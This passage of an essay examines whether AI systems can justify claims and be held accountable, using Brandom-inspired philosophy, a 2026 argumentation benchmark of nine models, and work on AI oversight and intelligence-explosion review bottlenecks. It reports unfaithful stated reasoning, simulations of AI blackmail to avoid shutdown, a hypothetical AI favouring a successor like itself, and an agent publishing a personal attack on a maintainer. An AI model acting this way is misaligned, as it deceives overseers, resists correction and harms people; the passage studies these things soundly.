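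The first premise is plausible, but people also get reasons from things that assert nothing, such as smoke, which is a reason to leave a building. Brandom himself accepts that we can infer from the parrot's squawk that a red object is present, so the conclusion is too strong unless it means only that a machine's word is not testimony. An argument does not even require the listener to take anyone's word for it. If a parrot happened to squawk a valid ten-line proof, a mathematician who followed it would be as justified as if a colleague had supplied it. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the mathematician now takes responsibility for the theorem, which is true, but the reasons still came from the parrot.

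The second premise is the weakest. In another of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but does not grab a favourite toy and run. The child does not really mean it, because the child does not grasp what follows from it. This is better evidence that making a claim requires understanding than that it requires moral responsibility. A seven-year-old can say that the house is on fire, mean it, and give good evidence, even though nobody would hold the child responsible as they would an adult. Companies make claims in their financial reports, and courts hold them to those claims even though a company cannot feel remorse.

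For the third premise, Sparrow and Flenady rely on a near-consensus among ethicists that machines are not moral agents. Their own explanation is that people can hold someone responsible only if they can tell real remorse from pretence, which they do through faces, voices and bodies that machines lack. They acknowledge that this explanation is controversial and say their argument does not depend on it. The consensus may well be right about current systems, but without an agreed explanation it is hard to tell which future systems it would cover.

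A weaker version of the argument is convincing. A machine's unsupported claim is only as credible as the machine's track record, and somebody has to decide whether that record is good enough. Sparrow and Flenady accept that this person need not understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a history of sound judgement has watched it perform reliably. They also think the community can always withdraw its trust later.

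This concession matters for the loop's speed because one person can vouch for a tool that then makes millions of decisions. For example, mathematicians who trust Lean's checker do not have to vouch separately for every proof it accepts.

### Whether a machine can play the game

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also uses Brandom's theory but reaches a different conclusion. The "space of reasons" is philosophers' term for the network of claims that people support or challenge with other claims. Marchettoni argues that the complexity of neural networks does not prevent AI systems from being rational agents. On this view, Brandom's practice is a kind of game, and any system that can play it has a place in that network.

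The disagreement is then about what counts as playing. A chess program plays chess even though losing does not embarrass it, because only the moves matter. If giving reasons is similar, a system plays when it draws the right conclusions, meets objections and withdraws refuted claims. Sparrow and Flenady hold that having something at stake is part of the game. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2026) raises a related objection, that language models only conform to regularities in how people talk and do not respond to the norms behind them. It is hard to see how an observer could test this, since a system that responds to the norms might produce the same text as one that does not.

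An observer can check how a system reacts when it loses an argument. Muhammad tried this on an answer from a language model by supposing a finding that contradicted one of the model's premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss how it might revise its view, but it did not clearly take back its claim. This is very little evidence, since it comes from a single answer.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, ran a much larger test. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas that had no clearly right answer and asked for an open-ended verdict on each. A judge model then identified the type of argument behind the verdict and asked the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, for instance, it would ask how likely those consequences are. After the tested model answered, two judge models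 scored whether its claims were reasonable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion.

Henselmans and colleagues did this separately for the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict and for the justification it gave the user. Of the 6,778 scored results, 18.2 per cent failed at least one criterion. The two judges agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the rest.

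| Model | Defences with a failure | Dilemmas where reasoning and justification used different types of argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | not measurable |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 37.5% |

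Two models account for about two thirds of the failures. Models usually failed because they qualified their claims under questioning. They contradicted themselves or abandoned the original argument in only 2.1 per cent of results, so Claude's high failure rate does not necessarily mean that it argued badly. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that a concession can be the right response to a good objection and that their scoring cannot distinguish such a concession from evasion, so a test that rewards firmness may penalise honesty.

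Most of these models can evidently answer questions about their verdicts, which is a large part of answerability. But the dilemmas had no affected person who could reject an answer, and models faced no consequences for a poor one. Models that can defend a verdict also do not necessarily stick to it. Henselmans and colleagues report that the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts stayed coherent when they acted as agents.

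### Stated reasons and real causes

The last column of the table is evidence about whether a model's stated reasons are the ones it used. Depending on the model, the justification relied on a different type of argument from the earlier reasoning in 20 to 42 per cent of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the justifications, perhaps because they are easier to defend briefly. The justifications also held up slightly worse under questioning. One model classified all the arguments, so some mismatches may be classification errors. Nobody outside OpenAI could make this comparison for GPT-5.4, because the company encrypts the model's reasoning.

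A model's written reasoning may also differ from what determined its answer. Henselmans and colleagues cite two experiments from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right choice was always "A". The models often followed the bias and wrote plausible arguments that never mentioned it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that more capable models tended to depend less on their written reasoning. Both experiments used models that are now very old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

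In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) tested how training changes the reasons models state. They trained three small models on everyday rules of fairness taken from Reddit, and trained separate copies on inverted rules that favoured self-interest. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether an AI assistant should reveal a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. Training on the inverted rules shifted the models' usual rationale from safety to self-interest, and changing the system prompt (a model's standing instructions) could suppress the shift or bring it out. In all three models, the chosen action and the stated rationale diverged systematically.

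*Follow the Norm* nevertheless treats these rationales as useful evidence, because a forum also judges people by the account they give rather than by brain processes it cannot observe. This is reasonable when the forum can check the reasons given for a particular decision, because if those reasons are good, it matters little whether they caused the decision.

Unfaithful reasons damage accountability more than justification, because faithfulness matters much more when the forum wants to know what the system will do next. Suppose a company asks an AI system to recommend one of two candidates to succeed it. The system picks the one with the higher score on a coding test and cites that score, but it actually chose that candidate because its code resembled the system's own. The recommendation is justified this time, but it may be wrong the next time, when the candidate with the more familiar style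 has the lower score, and the company will have had no warning.

### Agents that can be accountable

A third view is that developers could build accountability into the agents themselves. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what software agents would need to give accounts of their conduct and demand accounts from others. Their example is a fictional team of robots supervised by a human operator after an earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle not on its map. It arrives hours late, and the condition of injured people gets much worse.

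The operator questions both robots. The supply robot explains that its aerial map was two hours old, and that its rules allowed it to request a new one only if the current one was at least a day old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour, sends a drone with the supplies, and postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so that they can fly more often. When several of the mapping drones later break down, a supervisor calls the operator to account in turn.

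Nobody punishes the supply robot, but its account of what it did leads to a better rule. To take part in this process, an agent would have to record what it knew and which options it considered, select the relevant parts, and answer questions about what it would have done in other circumstances. These requirements are demanding, but they are engineering problems, and current language models can already do some of this.

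In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) draw on a literature review and interviews with 27 AI professionals to object that engineering cannot meet some requirements of accountability. Nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, and it has no concept of punishment and feels no remorse. One interviewee said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". They argue that if the system is the only candidate for accountable actor, no amount of effort will produce accountability.

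Whether this is right depends on the purpose of consequences. Lechterman reports that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders consider AI systems accountable but not responsible, because people can sanction a system by modifying or deleting it. Kun similarly argues that the purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct, and that rewards and punishments are only tools for doing so. If so, updating an AI system might improve its conduct more than a fine would.

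But accountability requires more than the ability to modify something. A mechanic who adjusts faulty brakes does not hold them to account. The actor also has to behave differently because it expects questions and judgement. Cranefield and Oren do expect this of a rational agent, which would try to avoid a sanction by putting more effort into the tasks it has to account for.

An agent with a motive to avoid sanctions also has a motive to hide its mistakes. *Follow the Norm* cites simulations in which AI systems resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. This suggests a dilemma, because a consequence that matters to the agent may make it less honest with the forum, while one that doesn't matter to it is only a repair. People have the same motive to hide mistakes, but developers would have to decide whether to give it to a machine.

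The independence of the forum is also a problem. Novelli and colleagues note that someone accountable only to themselves is not accountable at all. If copies of one model wrote the code, reviewed it and judged complaints about it, they would probably share many blind spots. A different model would be a better forum, and a person could at least raise concerns that neither model had.

### Consequences for an intelligence explosion

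These authors write about AI in general, so applying their arguments to an intelligence explosion is an inference. An explosion can happen without justification or accountability. If an AI system finds a training method that needs half the compute, the method works whether or not the system's report counts as an assertion. So even if Sparrow and Flenady's argument is entirely correct, it places no technical limit on the loop. It limits what people are entitled to believe and do based on a machine's report.

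If AI systems can justify decisions but can't be held accountable for them, institutions must either keep people involved in decisions and accept a human pace, or allow decisions that nobody is accountable for.

Human review limits progress more as the rest of the work gets faster. In the company whose improvement rounds last 160 days, people spend ten of those days checking and approving the new model. If AI makes the rest of the work ten times as fast, a round takes 25 days and review takes up 40 per cent of it; at a hundred times, the figures are 11.5 days and 87 per cent. Unless the company shortens the review, it can never complete rounds more than 16 times as quickly as before, however fast the AI becomes. Luuk found a similar effect in his simulations, where authorisation took up most of a skilled agent's time.

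A company in a race would have a strong incentive to keep requiring human approval but drop the scrutiny behind it. A reviewer who signs off 500 changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so people stay in the loop but decisions pass with little review. *No One to Blame* describes a related condition, "nominal responsibility", in which someone is responsible on paper but has no real authority to intervene. Sparrow and Flenady would add that it is unfair to hold people responsible for claims they had no way to verify.

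There is already a small example of a decision that nobody could be held accountable for. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, submitted code to the Python library matplotlib, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer under a human-seeming identity. According to *No One to Blame*, this happened too fast for any human oversight to intervene, and the agent's operator could not be identified for more than a week. An AI company would be much easier to identify, so the case is a better guide to what anonymous users might do than to what happens inside a large laboratory.

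Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose a way to keep accountability without slow review. People would set an agent's goals and limits in advance and specify when it must stop and ask. Afterwards they would inspect its records and revise the rules. Whoever set the terms would have to answer for the agent's conduct regardless of fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

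In an AI laboratory, a research director might let a system adopt any change to the training code that passes fixed tests and stays within a compute budget. The system would have to ask before it altered the tests, gave itself new permissions or replaced the model that runs the research. The director could not later blame the system for a harmful change. Approving changes this way is like vouching for a proof checker, except that no tests for AI research are nearly as reliable.

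The arrangement lets the same amount of human review cover more changes, but it does not remove the limit. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 changes a month and has to refer 100 of them, or 1 per cent, to people for review. If it becomes a hundred times as productive and the share stays the same, people will have 10,000 changes to review. For their workload to stay constant, the share they review has to fall as fast as the system's output rises. They can lower it by writing better rules or by asking to see less, and the number of reviews would be the same either way.
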